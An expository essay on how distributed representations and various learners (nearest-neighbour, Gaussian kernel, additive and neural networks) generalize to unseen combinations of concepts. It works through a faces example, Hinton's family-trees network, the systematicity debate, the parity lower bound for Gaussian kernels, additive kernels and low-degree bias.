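# How distributed representations generalize to unseen combinations of concepts, and where this fails

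## Local learners, distributed representations and unseen combinations

Compositional generalization means responding correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vision model trained on yellow apples and green bananas, which should recognise a green apple although its training data included none. People do this with little effort. Whether a machine learning system does it depends partly on its training data and partly on how it encodes inputs and turns them into predictions.

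A concept here is a way in which inputs vary, such as colour, and a concept value is one setting of it, such as green. Coverage is the set of value combinations that appear in the training data. An unseen combination is a set of values that never occurred together in training, although each occurred separately.

### Learners that rely on nearby examples

The simplest way to predict from examples is to look up similar ones. A nearest-neighbour learner stores the training set. Given a new input, it finds the closest stored examples and returns their average score or, if the task is to pick a category, their most common label.

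A kernel machine draws on all the examples at once and weights them by similarity. A kernel is a function K that scores how similar two inputs are, and the machine's prediction for an input x is

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, b is a constant, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ so that f comes close to the known answers. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, concentrate on the Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²). It equals 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ sets how fast it falls. With a small σ only the examples right beside x add anything to the sum, and far from every example the prediction drops back to b.

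Both methods can be local learners, whose prediction at a point depends mostly on the training examples near it. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe this as a form of local interpolation between neighbouring examples. Interpolation works well if nearby inputs have similar answers and every region of interest contains examples. The second condition becomes harder to meet when many things vary at once. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2005 paper that, for a wide class of kernel estimators, matching the error that n examples give in one dimension takes on the order of n^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. A problem that needs 100 examples with one varying quantity would need roughly 400,000 with ten. For some targets, the number of examples a Gaussian kernel machine needs provably grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

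### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network of simple computing units can represent entities. A local representation gives each entity its own unit. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, training changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. With a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, so the same change also strengthens the network's prediction that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, further changes weaken the link between onions and the units that all apes share, so that liking onions becomes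 tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

Hinton and colleagues point out that local and distributed schemes become hard to tell apart if a designer lets activity spread from one local unit to the units for similar things. The word "distributed" also covers codes that treat unseen combinations very differently. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, compares several ways to encode coloured shapes. One has separate units for colours and for shapes, so a red circle activates the "red" unit and the "circle" unit. Another gives each coloured shape its own on-off pattern over four units, which allows up to sixteen coloured shapes. In this second code, the pattern for a red circle need not resemble the patterns for other red things. Olah links generalization beyond nearby examples only to the first kind of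 code.

### A worked example with faces

Suppose drawings of faces vary in three concepts, glasses, hat and beard, each present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The training data contain four faces and their scores. The plain face scores 0, the face with only glasses 1, the face with only a hat 2 and the face with only a beard 4. The other four combinations are unseen. Three units encode each face, one per concept, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

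An additive learner assumes that the score is a baseline plus a fixed contribution from each feature:

f = w₀ + w₁·glasses + w₂·hat + w₃·beard

The plain face fixes w₀ at 0, and the other three training faces then fix the contributions at 1, 2 and 4. For the face with all three features, the learner predicts 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

A nearest-neighbour learner measures distances instead. The face with all three features differs from each single-feature face in two features and from the plain face in three. The single-feature faces therefore tie as nearest, and the learner averages their scores to get (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33. Changing the number of neighbours would not raise the prediction to 7, because an average of training scores cannot exceed the largest one, 4.

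The Gaussian kernel machine has no such ceiling, since its coefficients can be large or negative. If g is the kernel's value for two faces that differ in one feature, its value for faces that differ in m features is gᵐ, because their squared distance is m. With b = 0 and an exact fit to the four training faces, the coefficients are 1/(1 − g²), 2/(1 − g²) and 4/(1 − g²) for the single-feature faces and −7g/(1 − g²) for the plain one. The prediction for the face with all three features is then 7g². This is close to 0 for a narrow kernel, where g is near 0, and approaches the additive answer of 7 as the kernel widens and g approaches 1.

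| Unseen face | Additive learner | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian, narrow (g = 0.1) | Gaussian, wide (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses and hat | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Glasses and beard | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hat and beard | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| All three | 7 | 2.33 | 0.07 | 5.67 |

How local a Gaussian kernel machine is therefore depends on its width. Every learner in the table fits the four training faces perfectly, so the training data can't be used to choose between them. The answer 7 is right if the features contribute separately, but wrong if, for example, a hat pulled low cancels the effect of the glasses.

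The additive assumption reduces the number of examples a learner needs. There are 2ᵏ combinations of k binary concepts, but k + 1 examples determine an additive rule, provided that they include a baseline and one change for each concept, or something equivalent. For 20 concepts, 21 examples are enough to cover 1,048,576 combinations.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) extend this arithmetic to probabilistic models of images. They add energies rather than pixels, with each attribute contributing one energy term to the exponent of the image's probability density. Their running example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, where any three of the four groups determine the fourth. The energy for a waterbird on land equals the energy for a waterbird on water, minus that for a landbird on water, plus that for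 a landbird on land. For m attributes with d values each, where d is large, they prove that 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations are enough to determine all dᵐ with probability above 1 − 1/c.

A separate unit for each part is not enough when the target is not additive. Hinton and colleagues use a tiny vocabulary in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. Suppose a decision unit adds up one weight per letter and fires above a threshold. Between them, the two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so both pairs have the same total. If both words exceed the threshold, at least one non-word must too. Adding units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le* solves the problem. But such units are a step back towards a local code, and training on other pairs does not set the weight of a unit whose own pair never occurs.

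### Is the learner local, or the representation?

The faces help separate these two questions, which are easy to confuse. All the figures in the table come from a distributed code. If each of the eight faces instead has its own unit, any two faces differ in exactly two units, so an unseen face is equally far from all four training faces. A nearest-neighbour learner then averages the four training scores and predicts 1.75 for every unseen face.

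The linear learner, which was the additive learner on the three-feature code, does no better. The unit for the face with all three features was inactive throughout training, so its weight stayed at its starting value. Using a learner that is not itself local doesn't help here, because the faces share no parts in this code.

The reverse case is a local learner given a better code. Suppose the task is only to tell whether a face has a hat. A face with glasses, hat and beard may be closest in pixels to a bearded face without a hat, because a beard covers many pixels. If a trained network supplies a feature that responds only to hats, the face has the same feature value as the training face with a hat, so its nearest neighbour gives the right label.

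Learned features can considerably outperform raw pixels even in ordinary recognition. *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026), a study of an ancient Roman shorthand, compares nearest neighbours on raw pixels with nearest neighbours on features from four trained networks. On the first measure in its results, pixels scored 4.2 and the learned features scored between 25.2 and 38.8. The study did not withhold combinations, so it is evidence about the value of learned features in general, not about compositional generalization.

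Kernel machines allow the same separation. Bengio and colleagues observe in their 2012 review that learning a representation and then applying a kernel machine to it amounts to learning the kernel. Lippl and Stachenfeld study codes in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2024). They prove that for inputs with two components, a kernel machine's output for an unseen pair is always a sum of one value for each component, though the values may be wrong. In the faces example, 7g² is such a sum, g²·1 + g²·2 + g²·4, in which a narrow kernel has shrunk every contribution.

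A single network can behave in both ways. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test with two colours and two shapes. The learner sees three of the four combinations, labelled by colour, and must then label the fourth. A learner that has learned the rule goes by colour, as people typically do. A learner that compares the new item with stored examples has no reason to prefer either label, because one example has the same colour and another, with the opposite label, has the same shape.

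*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applies this design to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The networks followed the rule when the three combinations were part of training, but went by similarity to the examples when the combinations appeared only in the input at test time. Earlier training on sequences that required a rule could overcome this reliance on similarity.

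### Testing on unseen combinations

Researchers usually test a learning system on a random share of the data held out from training. With thousands of photographs of the eight kinds of face, a random split would put all eight kinds in both the training and test sets. A nearest-neighbour learner could then match each test photograph to a training photograph with the same combination of glasses, hat and beard. This tests whether the learner recognizes new examples of combinations it has already seen. A compositional test has to keep some combinations out of the training set entirely and test the learner on those.

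In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) showed that networks can score much lower on new combinations of familiar elements than on a random test split. They generated about 239,000 questions, many of them about films, and trained networks to translate each question into a database query. Their compositional split keeps the frequency of each element about equal in the training and test sets while making the combinations as different as possible. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test might include "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Three network designs of the time scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split and between 14.9% and 18.9% on the compositional one.

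Combinations that are rare in training are also much easier to classify than combinations that are absent. Mahajan and colleagues found that the standard splits of several benchmarks for uneven data contain every combination, so they removed one combination at a time from the training data. On MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy on its worst combination fell from 68.0% to an average of 7.5%. The accuracy of their own method, which builds in additivity, fell from 74.7% to 58.7%.

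Every concept value must still appear somewhere in training. If no training face had a beard, any value of w₃ would fit the data equally well, and the additive rule would give no definite prediction for bearded faces. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, state this condition formally and test it on networks that draw two simple shapes from a description of each. Their main training set closely resembles the faces example, with one shape held at a base setting while the other varies.

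An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.948 on new images of the kind it had trained on, but −0.500 over all combinations. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average image. The same design scored 0.931 when its training examples came from all combinations, so it had the capacity for the task. A network built to draw each shape separately and then overlay them scored 0.951 over all combinations after training on only the restricted set. When the training set omitted a range of horizontal positions for one shape, this network's errors appeared exactly in that range.

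Unseen combinations also differ in how far they are from the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues grade tests by how many concept values a test item shares with its closest training item, and trained more than 5,000 vision models across the grades. No model generalized properly when the values were new, and almost all were perfect when the test repeated trained combinations. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values. On this scale, the face with glasses and a hat is an easier test than the face with all three features, because it shares two of its three values with a training face, while the face with all three features shares only one.

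## Hinton's family trees: predicting relationships never shown

In the faces example, a designer chose the three features and gave each its own unit. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) tested whether a network could find useful features itself, given only a list of facts about who is related to whom.

### The task and the network

The facts come from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer is married to Charles.

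Each fact has the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), for example (Colin, father, James). The three positions are roles, and whatever occupies a role is its filler. There are twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to produce the person who completes the fact. Across the two trees, 104 such questions have an answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and withheld four. (Later papers sometimes count 112 facts, because eight of the questions, about uncles and aunts, have two answers each.)

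The network has five layers, and activity passes through them in order:

1. The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. One unit in each group is active.
2. The second layer has six units that receive input only from the people and six that receive input only from the relationships.
3. A central layer of 12 units combines the two groups.
4. The fourth layer has six units.
5. The output layer has 24 units, one for each possible answer.

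The input is a local representation, so Colin's code has no more in common with his sister's than with an Italian grandmother's. Any useful similarity between people has to come from training. The six-unit group in the second layer is too small to give each of the 24 people a separate unit. Hinton (1989) explains in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that this bottleneck forces the network to represent people by patterns over several units.

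Meaningful codes are favoured because the layers above the bottleneck have to produce the right answers from them. The bottleneck alone does not make the codes meaningful, since six on-off units allow 64 patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes. Hinton points out that random patterns of this kind would remove the ability to generalize sensibly.

Hinton trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how the error at the output would change with each weight and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The network went through the 100 examples 1,500 times. All weights also shrank by 0.2% after each update, so only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large.

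### What a local learner would answer

Suppose (Colin, father, James) is withheld from training, and no other withheld fact is about Colin or fathers. The network is then trained on Colin with other relationships and on "father" with other people, but never on the two together.

When a nearest-neighbour learner uses the input code to find Colin's father, 15 training questions are equally close, because each shares either the person or the relationship. Four are about Colin and 11 are about other people's fathers. James, the correct answer, is the answer to only one of them, the question about Charlotte's father, while each of the other five fathers in the two trees is the answer to two. The learner would therefore rank all five above James.

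Counting which inputs and outputs occurred together works no better. In training, Colin appears as person 1 with his mother, sister, uncles and aunts as answers, but never with James, so Colin is negatively correlated with the correct answer to the withheld question. Hinton notes that the same is true of all the withheld questions. A network with direct connections from input to output would have the same problem, because every training example with Colin as person 1 would push down the weight from Colin to James.

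### What the network learned

Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights. It answered all four withheld questions correctly in one run and three of the four in the other. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit's activity was above 0.5 and every other unit's was below. The separation was less sharp than on the training questions, where correct units were above 0.8 and the rest below 0.2.

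The weights into the six person units show which features the network learned to encode. One unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these features explicitly. Most units other than the first did not encode nationality, so English people had codes very similar to those of their Italian counterparts.

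None of the six person units encoded sex. Hinton attributed this to the twelve relationship words, which all determine the sex of the answer and so make the sex of person 1 redundant. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a word such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the sex of person 1.

With such features, a few general rules, which Hinton calls micro-inferences, can replace many separate facts. For example, the father of an Italian is Italian, and the father of someone in the middle generation belongs to the oldest generation. For the question about Colin's father, rules like these narrow the answer to the English men of the middle generation, Arthur, James and Charles. The network needs further information, such as the branch of the family, to choose James.

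As in the example of chimpanzees, gorillas and onions, training on one person also changes predictions about people with similar codes. The size of this effect follows from the learning rule. In the simplest version of back-propagation, the weight from unit i to unit j changes in proportion to −δⱼyᵢ. Here yᵢ is the activity of unit i, and δⱼ is the rate at which the error rises with the total input to unit j. Now present a different question, which gives unit i the activity y′ᵢ. The total input to unit j for this second question has changed in proportion to

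−δⱼ Σ yᵢy′ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the units that feed unit j. The sum measures how much the two codes overlap. It is zero for the input units of two different people, but large in the second layer if their codes there are similar. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts, which favours similar codes. A change that makes the network more likely to name James as Charlotte's father then also makes it more likely to name him as Colin's.

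Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks*, examine the common claim that networks need overlapping features to generalize. They note that earlier studies often supplied the overlap through the choice of input code or pre-training. In the family tree experiment, the network learned the overlapping features by training on the task itself.

### How strong the evidence is

Seven correct answers out of eight is much better than guessing, since a random choice among 24 people would be right about 4% of the time. But eight answers give only a rough estimate of how often the network would succeed in general. Even if they had been independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to over 99%. They were not independent, because both runs used the same four questions.

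The test was also easy in that the training set included 96% of the questions. Paccanaro and Hinton write in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 network had trouble generalizing when many facts were missing. Their newer method represents each person by a vector and each relationship by a matrix. Training adjusts both so that multiplying Colin's vector by the "father" matrix gives a result close to James's vector. With 28 of the 112 facts withheld, this method could generally complete all 112.

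Paccanaro and Hinton also argue that testing only questions that have an answer is too generous. The trees don't record Christopher's father, for example, and a system in real use would not be told in advance which questions are unanswerable. They added a "don't know" response and tested all 288 pairings of a person and a relationship. The system correctly answered the 12 withheld questions that had an answer, though it sometimes put part of the probability on "don't know". For unanswerable questions, it almost always put all the probability on "don't know".

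It is also uncertain whether the network used one family to answer questions about the other. Hinton saw signs that it did, because it gave counterparts similar codes and tended slightly to activate the answer's counterpart in the other tree. But the network could also have found Colin's father from the facts about Charlotte, without using the Italian family. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, argue that the original test items were unsuitable and point out that the study had no control condition to show that the network drew analogies between the families. They addressed both problems and reran the task, and their results support Hinton's conclusion more strongly than his own did.

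Learning two families together is still different from learning a new one quickly. *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans* (Phillips, 1998) considers a series of small puzzles with the same hidden structure but new symbols each time. Each puzzle has four states and two operations that move between them, which gives eight questions. By the fourth puzzle, people answered six of the eight correctly, which is the maximum because nobody can work out the first two answers before learning what the new symbols stand for.

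A network that shared its internal weights between puzzles, as Hinton's shares them between families, showed no such transfer. Many settings of the weights fitted the new training examples but not the remaining questions. Phillips calculates that restricting the network to four internal states would allow at most four correct predictions. To reach six, the network must also enforce the rule that each symbol matches exactly one state.

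### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) raised a more general objection to connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. It starts from the observation that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. A traveller who memorizes a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but anyone who speaks the language can understand both.

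Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" consist of the same parts in different arrangements. A symbol system combines parts by general rules, so if it can build one arrangement it can build the other. In a network, they argue, the units for the two thoughts have no structural relation to each other, and a designer can build or train a network with only one of them as easily as a network with both. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a symbol system. In that case, they say, the symbol system would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware that runs it.

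They apply the argument to Hinton's proposal to use separate units for the same concept in different roles. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are basic features, the two have no more in common than either has with "has a handle". Nothing then explains why a mind that can represent one can also represent the other.

The family tree network represents Colin with an input unit when he is person 1 and an output unit when he is person 2, and the two units have separate weights. The training set may well contain (James, son, Colin). A person could immediately conclude from this that James is Colin's father, but the network has no direct way to reverse the fact.

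Hinton anticipated part of this criticism. In his 1986 paper, he argues that role-specific codes make retrieval efficient, since a search for facts with John as agent should not return every fact about John. He also cites earlier work in which a network translates between these codes and a single standard code for each concept, but the family tree network has no such mechanism. Paccanaro and Hinton's later method uses the same vector for a person in both roles. It still learns a separate matrix for each relationship, so nothing requires the matrices for "father" and "son" to be consistent with each other.

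### The connectionist replies

One early reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn was that they had described the wrong kind of network. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) point to many attempts to represent structure in networks and conclude that structured representation can't be the main point of disagreement. One such attempt is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed for binding fillers to roles in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*.

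Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would rule out even networks that implement a symbol system, which everyone agrees can represent structured thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with local codes, which have one unit per concept, and extend their conclusion to distributed codes without making an exception for these networks. Chalmers locates the mistake in that extension. In a distributed code, the pattern for John can vary with his role in the sentence, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" can have different codes that use the same units.

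He also trained one network to compress 250 short sentences into patterns over 13 units. Half the sentences were active, such as "John loves Michael", and half were the corresponding passives. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive, without first decoding it into words. After training on 75 pairs, it was correct on all 50 remaining active sentences. Accuracy on the reverse task was also 100%.

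This test is larger than Hinton's, and training covered a smaller share of the combinations. However, the compression network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Chalmers does not present the experiment as a model of how people learn, because people can master the passive without seeing more than half of all possible sentences.

Fodor and McLaughlin, in a 1990 rejoinder that Chalmers quotes, argue that examples of this kind show only that a network can be systematic, while connectionists have to explain why minds always are. The family tree results illustrate this gap, because the same design, trained on the same facts, answered four questions correctly from one set of starting weights and three from another.

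Chalmers responded that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, a full explanation would identify a property that makes networks systematic and then show that normal development reliably produces it. He thought connectionists had done the first but not the second. A year later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed the debate, listed several models proposed as answers, and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

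Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, shifted attention from what networks can represent to what they can learn. People apply universal rules to arbitrary new items, and Marcus argues that the popular networks of the time could not learn to do so outside the space of their training examples. Hinton's network has this limit. If it had an input unit for a 25th person who appeared in no training fact, the weights from that unit would carry no information about the person's nationality, generation or branch. The network would have to train on some facts about that person before it could use its micro-inferences to infer the rest. SCAN, a later benchmark of simple commands, tests a related case in which the network has seen a word, but only in very few contexts.

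## Parity: why Gaussian kernels can need exponentially many examples

The family trees contain so few facts that a local learner could store nearly all of them. With 20 or 30 varying concepts, examples usually cover only a small fraction of the combinations. Bengio and colleagues proved in 2005 that a Gaussian kernel machine needs examples of at least half of all combinations to learn parity, a very simple function.

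### The parity theorem

Parity maps a string of d bits to 1 if the number of ones is even and to −1 if it is odd. For example, 00 and 11 have the value 1, while 01 and 10 have the value −1. The 2ᵈ possible strings are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. A corner's nearest neighbours differ from it in exactly one bit, so they all have the opposite value.

The theorem applies to the weighted sum introduced earlier, f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the Gaussians all have the same width and are centered on corners of the cube. If the sign of f matches parity at every corner, at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ of the coefficients aᵢ must be non-zero. Each Gaussian is centered on a training example, so the machine needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ examples. For d = 20, that is 524,288 of the 1,048,576 strings.

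The bound can't be improved, because a positive weight on every even corner and a negative b solve the problem. But a learner trained only on the even corners would be unlikely to find this solution, since all of those corners have the value 1 and give no reason to make b negative.

The theorem only rules out perfect accuracy. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), a longer account of the same work, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux trained a support vector machine (a kernel classifier) on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits. It misclassified 90% of 20,000 test strings, much worse than guessing. Slightly under 90% of the test strings differed from their nearest training string in exactly one bit, so they had the opposite parity, but the machine tended to give them that string's label. In every parity experiment, the error on new strings was at least 50%.

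### How the proof works

The proof starts with b = 0, where a stronger statement holds: every corner has a non-zero coefficient whose sign is the corner's parity. As before, g is the kernel's value for two inputs that differ in one bit, and it lies between 0 and 1.

With one bit, there are two corners, with coefficients a₀ and a₁. Solving parity requires

a₀ + g·a₁ > 0 and a₁ + g·a₀ < 0.

Together these force a₀ to be positive and a₁ to be negative.

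The induction step assumes that the statement holds for d − 1 bits. The last bit splits the d-dimensional cube into two halves, and each corner has a partner in the other half that differs only in that bit. On the first half, where the last bit is 0, the Gaussian centered on a corner's partner equals the corner's own Gaussian scaled down by the factor g. There, f acts as a machine for d − 1 bits with coefficients a⁰ + g·a¹, where a⁰ belongs to the corner and a¹ to its partner. This smaller machine solves parity, so by assumption a⁰ + g·a¹ has the sign of the corner's parity. On the second half, parity is reversed, so a¹ + g·a⁰ has the opposite sign. Up to an overall sign, these are the inequalities from the one-bit case, and they force a⁰ and a¹ to have the required signs.

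With the constant b, the minimum number of non-zero coefficients falls from 2ᵈ to 2ᵈ⁻¹. Every corner has the same number of other corners at each distance, so equal Gaussians on all the corners add up to the same value at every corner. Replacing b with these Gaussians adds the same constant c to every coefficient. If fewer than half of the original coefficients were non-zero, at least one even corner and one odd corner would have started with a coefficient of zero. Both coefficients would now equal c, but coefficients on even and odd corners must have opposite signs.

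### Limits of the theorem

A companion result, which does not involve the cube, is that the output of a machine with k Gaussians of equal width can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line. If a line crosses a wavy boundary between two classes 19 times, the machine needs at least 10 Gaussians to reproduce the boundary. This minimum depends on how many times the target changes sign along the line, whatever the number of dimensions. Approximating the boundary can take far fewer Gaussians. If most of the data lie far from the waves, a straight boundary may be good enough, and two Gaussians can produce one.

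The parity theorem also depends on where the Gaussians are centred. Bengio and colleagues show that d + 1 Gaussians suffice if their centres can be anywhere. The construction spaces d + 1 centres equally along the diagonal from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner and gives the Gaussians alternating signs. A corner with j ones projects onto the centre numbered j, counting from zero. The corner's distance from the diagonal weakens all the Gaussians by the same factor, so f has the same sign at the corner as at its projection. If the Gaussians are narrow enough, this sign gives the parity of j. For d = 20, the construction needs 21 Gaussians instead of 524,288. But all the centres except the two at the ends lie inside the cube, where there are no training examples, so an ordinary kernel machine could not use them.

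A problem with many input dimensions can also be easy if the data lie on a smooth surface of low dimension, because the number of examples needed then depends on the surface's dimension. Photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but they vary only with the angle of rotation, so a local learner can cover the full turn with a modest number of pictures.

Parity extends to a smooth function on the whole cube that depends only on the sum of the inputs. Bengio and colleagues use this fact to answer the possible objection that parity is artificial, or too irregular to learn without strong prior knowledge. Parity also has a very short description as a computer program, so a learner with a quite general preference for short programs could find it from few examples.

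### What reusable features add

In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues argue for distributed representations by counting the regions of input space a learner can distinguish. Nearest-neighbour learners, decision trees and Gaussian kernel machines need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions they distinguish. A code with N yes-or-no features can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions.

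The gain comes from reusing the parameters that define each feature. They apply to every input with that feature, even inputs that are far apart, whereas a local learner sets separate parameters for each region. However, 2ᴺ is the maximum number of regions that N features can distinguish. If each feature divides a plane with a straight line, three features can distinguish at most seven regions rather than eight.

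A model can tell regions apart and still give wrong answers for them. The d bits of the parity problem are d features that distinguish all 2ᵈ corners, but an additive rule on these features can't compute parity even for two bits, for the same reason that a unit that adds up letters could not separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*.

A network with a hidden layer can represent parity, but training may still fail to find the right weights. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. A layer of d + 1 such units can compute parity on d bits exactly. But from the usual random starting weights, gradient descent with added noise makes almost no progress unless the number of steps grows exponentially with d. This happens even though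 the training signal is an average over the whole cube, so no combination is missing. Each hidden unit responds on one side of a flat boundary, and for almost any random boundary, the contributions of the even and odd corners on that side nearly cancel, which leaves almost no signal about how to change the unit's weights.

The examples also contain enough information to identify the target. If a learner is restricted to parities of subsets of the bits, each example gives it one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A number of random examples proportional to d is enough to solve for the subset. The kernel machine fails because it is built on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar values, and Shoshani and Shamir's network fails because of its training procedure.

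The choice and order of examples can change the second outcome. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the parity of 30 bits. It failed with up to 100,000 examples in random order, but succeeded when training began with strings close to the one whose parity is trivially 1 and gradually added more distant ones. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) describes a related effect for a function of six inputs hidden among 50. A network learned faster when each input was split more unevenly between its two values.

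Some targets can be learned without exponentially many examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses data generated by simple grammars, in which small parts combine into larger ones at several levels. The number of examples needed to learn these grammars grows only polynomially with input size. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), researchers have also used parities to separate networks that learn features from methods whose features are fixed, so parity is not always hard for networks.

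### Kernels that reach distant points

The theorem is about Gaussian kernels, and other kernels need not be local. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, answer Bengio and colleagues with a kernel that compares two inputs one coordinate at a time and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = Σ kᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Each kᵢ may be a narrow Gaussian in one coordinate. A Gaussian kernel on the whole input multiplies these terms, so a large difference in any one coordinate makes the similarity close to zero. The additive kernel sums them, so two inputs that share a coordinate remain similar even if they are far apart in all the others.

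This kernel can produce only additive functions. In the earlier example with glasses, hats and beards, it therefore predicts exactly 7 for the face with all three features, no matter how narrow the one-coordinate Gaussians are.

Duvenaud and colleagues tested the idea with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose average prediction is also a weighted sum of kernels. The target was the sum of two sine curves, one for each coordinate, and the training points covered only a small L-shaped area. The model recovered both curves and predicted a peak far from any training point. A Gaussian kernel cannot extend to that region in a comparable way.

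The full model also includes products of two or more coordinates, up to the product of all of them, which is the ordinary Gaussian kernel. It learns from the data how much weight to give each number of coordinates. On a dataset about concrete, 70.6% of the weight went to single coordinates, and the squared error was 0.089, compared with 0.157 for the Gaussian kernel. On another dataset, pumadyn-8nh, 99.5% went to the product of all eight coordinates, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.316 and 0.317.

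Parity is an extreme example of the second kind, because it depends on all the bits jointly. A sum over single coordinates can't represent it. A kernel built for this one task could define the similarity of two strings as the product of their parities. A single training example would then determine the answer for every string, but choosing that kernel would require already knowing the rule.

### The preference for low-degree functions

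When the training data omits some combinations, many functions fit it perfectly. Abbe and colleagues study which of these functions a network learns. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that every function of the bits becomes a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a function is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any of its terms. If −1 represents a 1, parity is the product x₁x₂…x_d, which has degree d.

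Their answer for several kinds of network is the minimum-degree interpolator, the function that fits the training data with the least weight on the highest-degree terms, then the least on the next highest, and so on.

Take the product x₁x₂ as the target, and suppose that x₁ is always 1 in training. On the training data, the product is equal to x₂, which has degree 1 instead of 2. A learner that prefers low degree therefore ignores x₁:

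| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct value, x₁x₂ | Lowest-degree fit, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

The low-degree fit matches every training input but gets every unseen input wrong. A nearest-neighbour learner makes the same predictions here, because each unseen input has the same x₂ as its closest training input. Since x₁ = −1 never appeared in training, this case tests a new value as well as new combinations.

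Withholding only (−1, −1) gives a true unseen combination. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the other three inputs but predicts −3 for this one, where the correct value is 1. A Gaussian kernel machine with no bias term (b = 0) predicts −2g − g², where g is the kernel value between two inputs that differ in one coordinate. This prediction is just below 0 for a narrow kernel and approaches −3 as the kernel widens, so its sign is wrong at every width.

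The same preference for low degree gives the right answer when features contribute separately. For the four training faces, the lowest-degree fit is the additive rule, which predicts 7. Whether this preference helps on unseen combinations therefore depends on whether the target has low degree.

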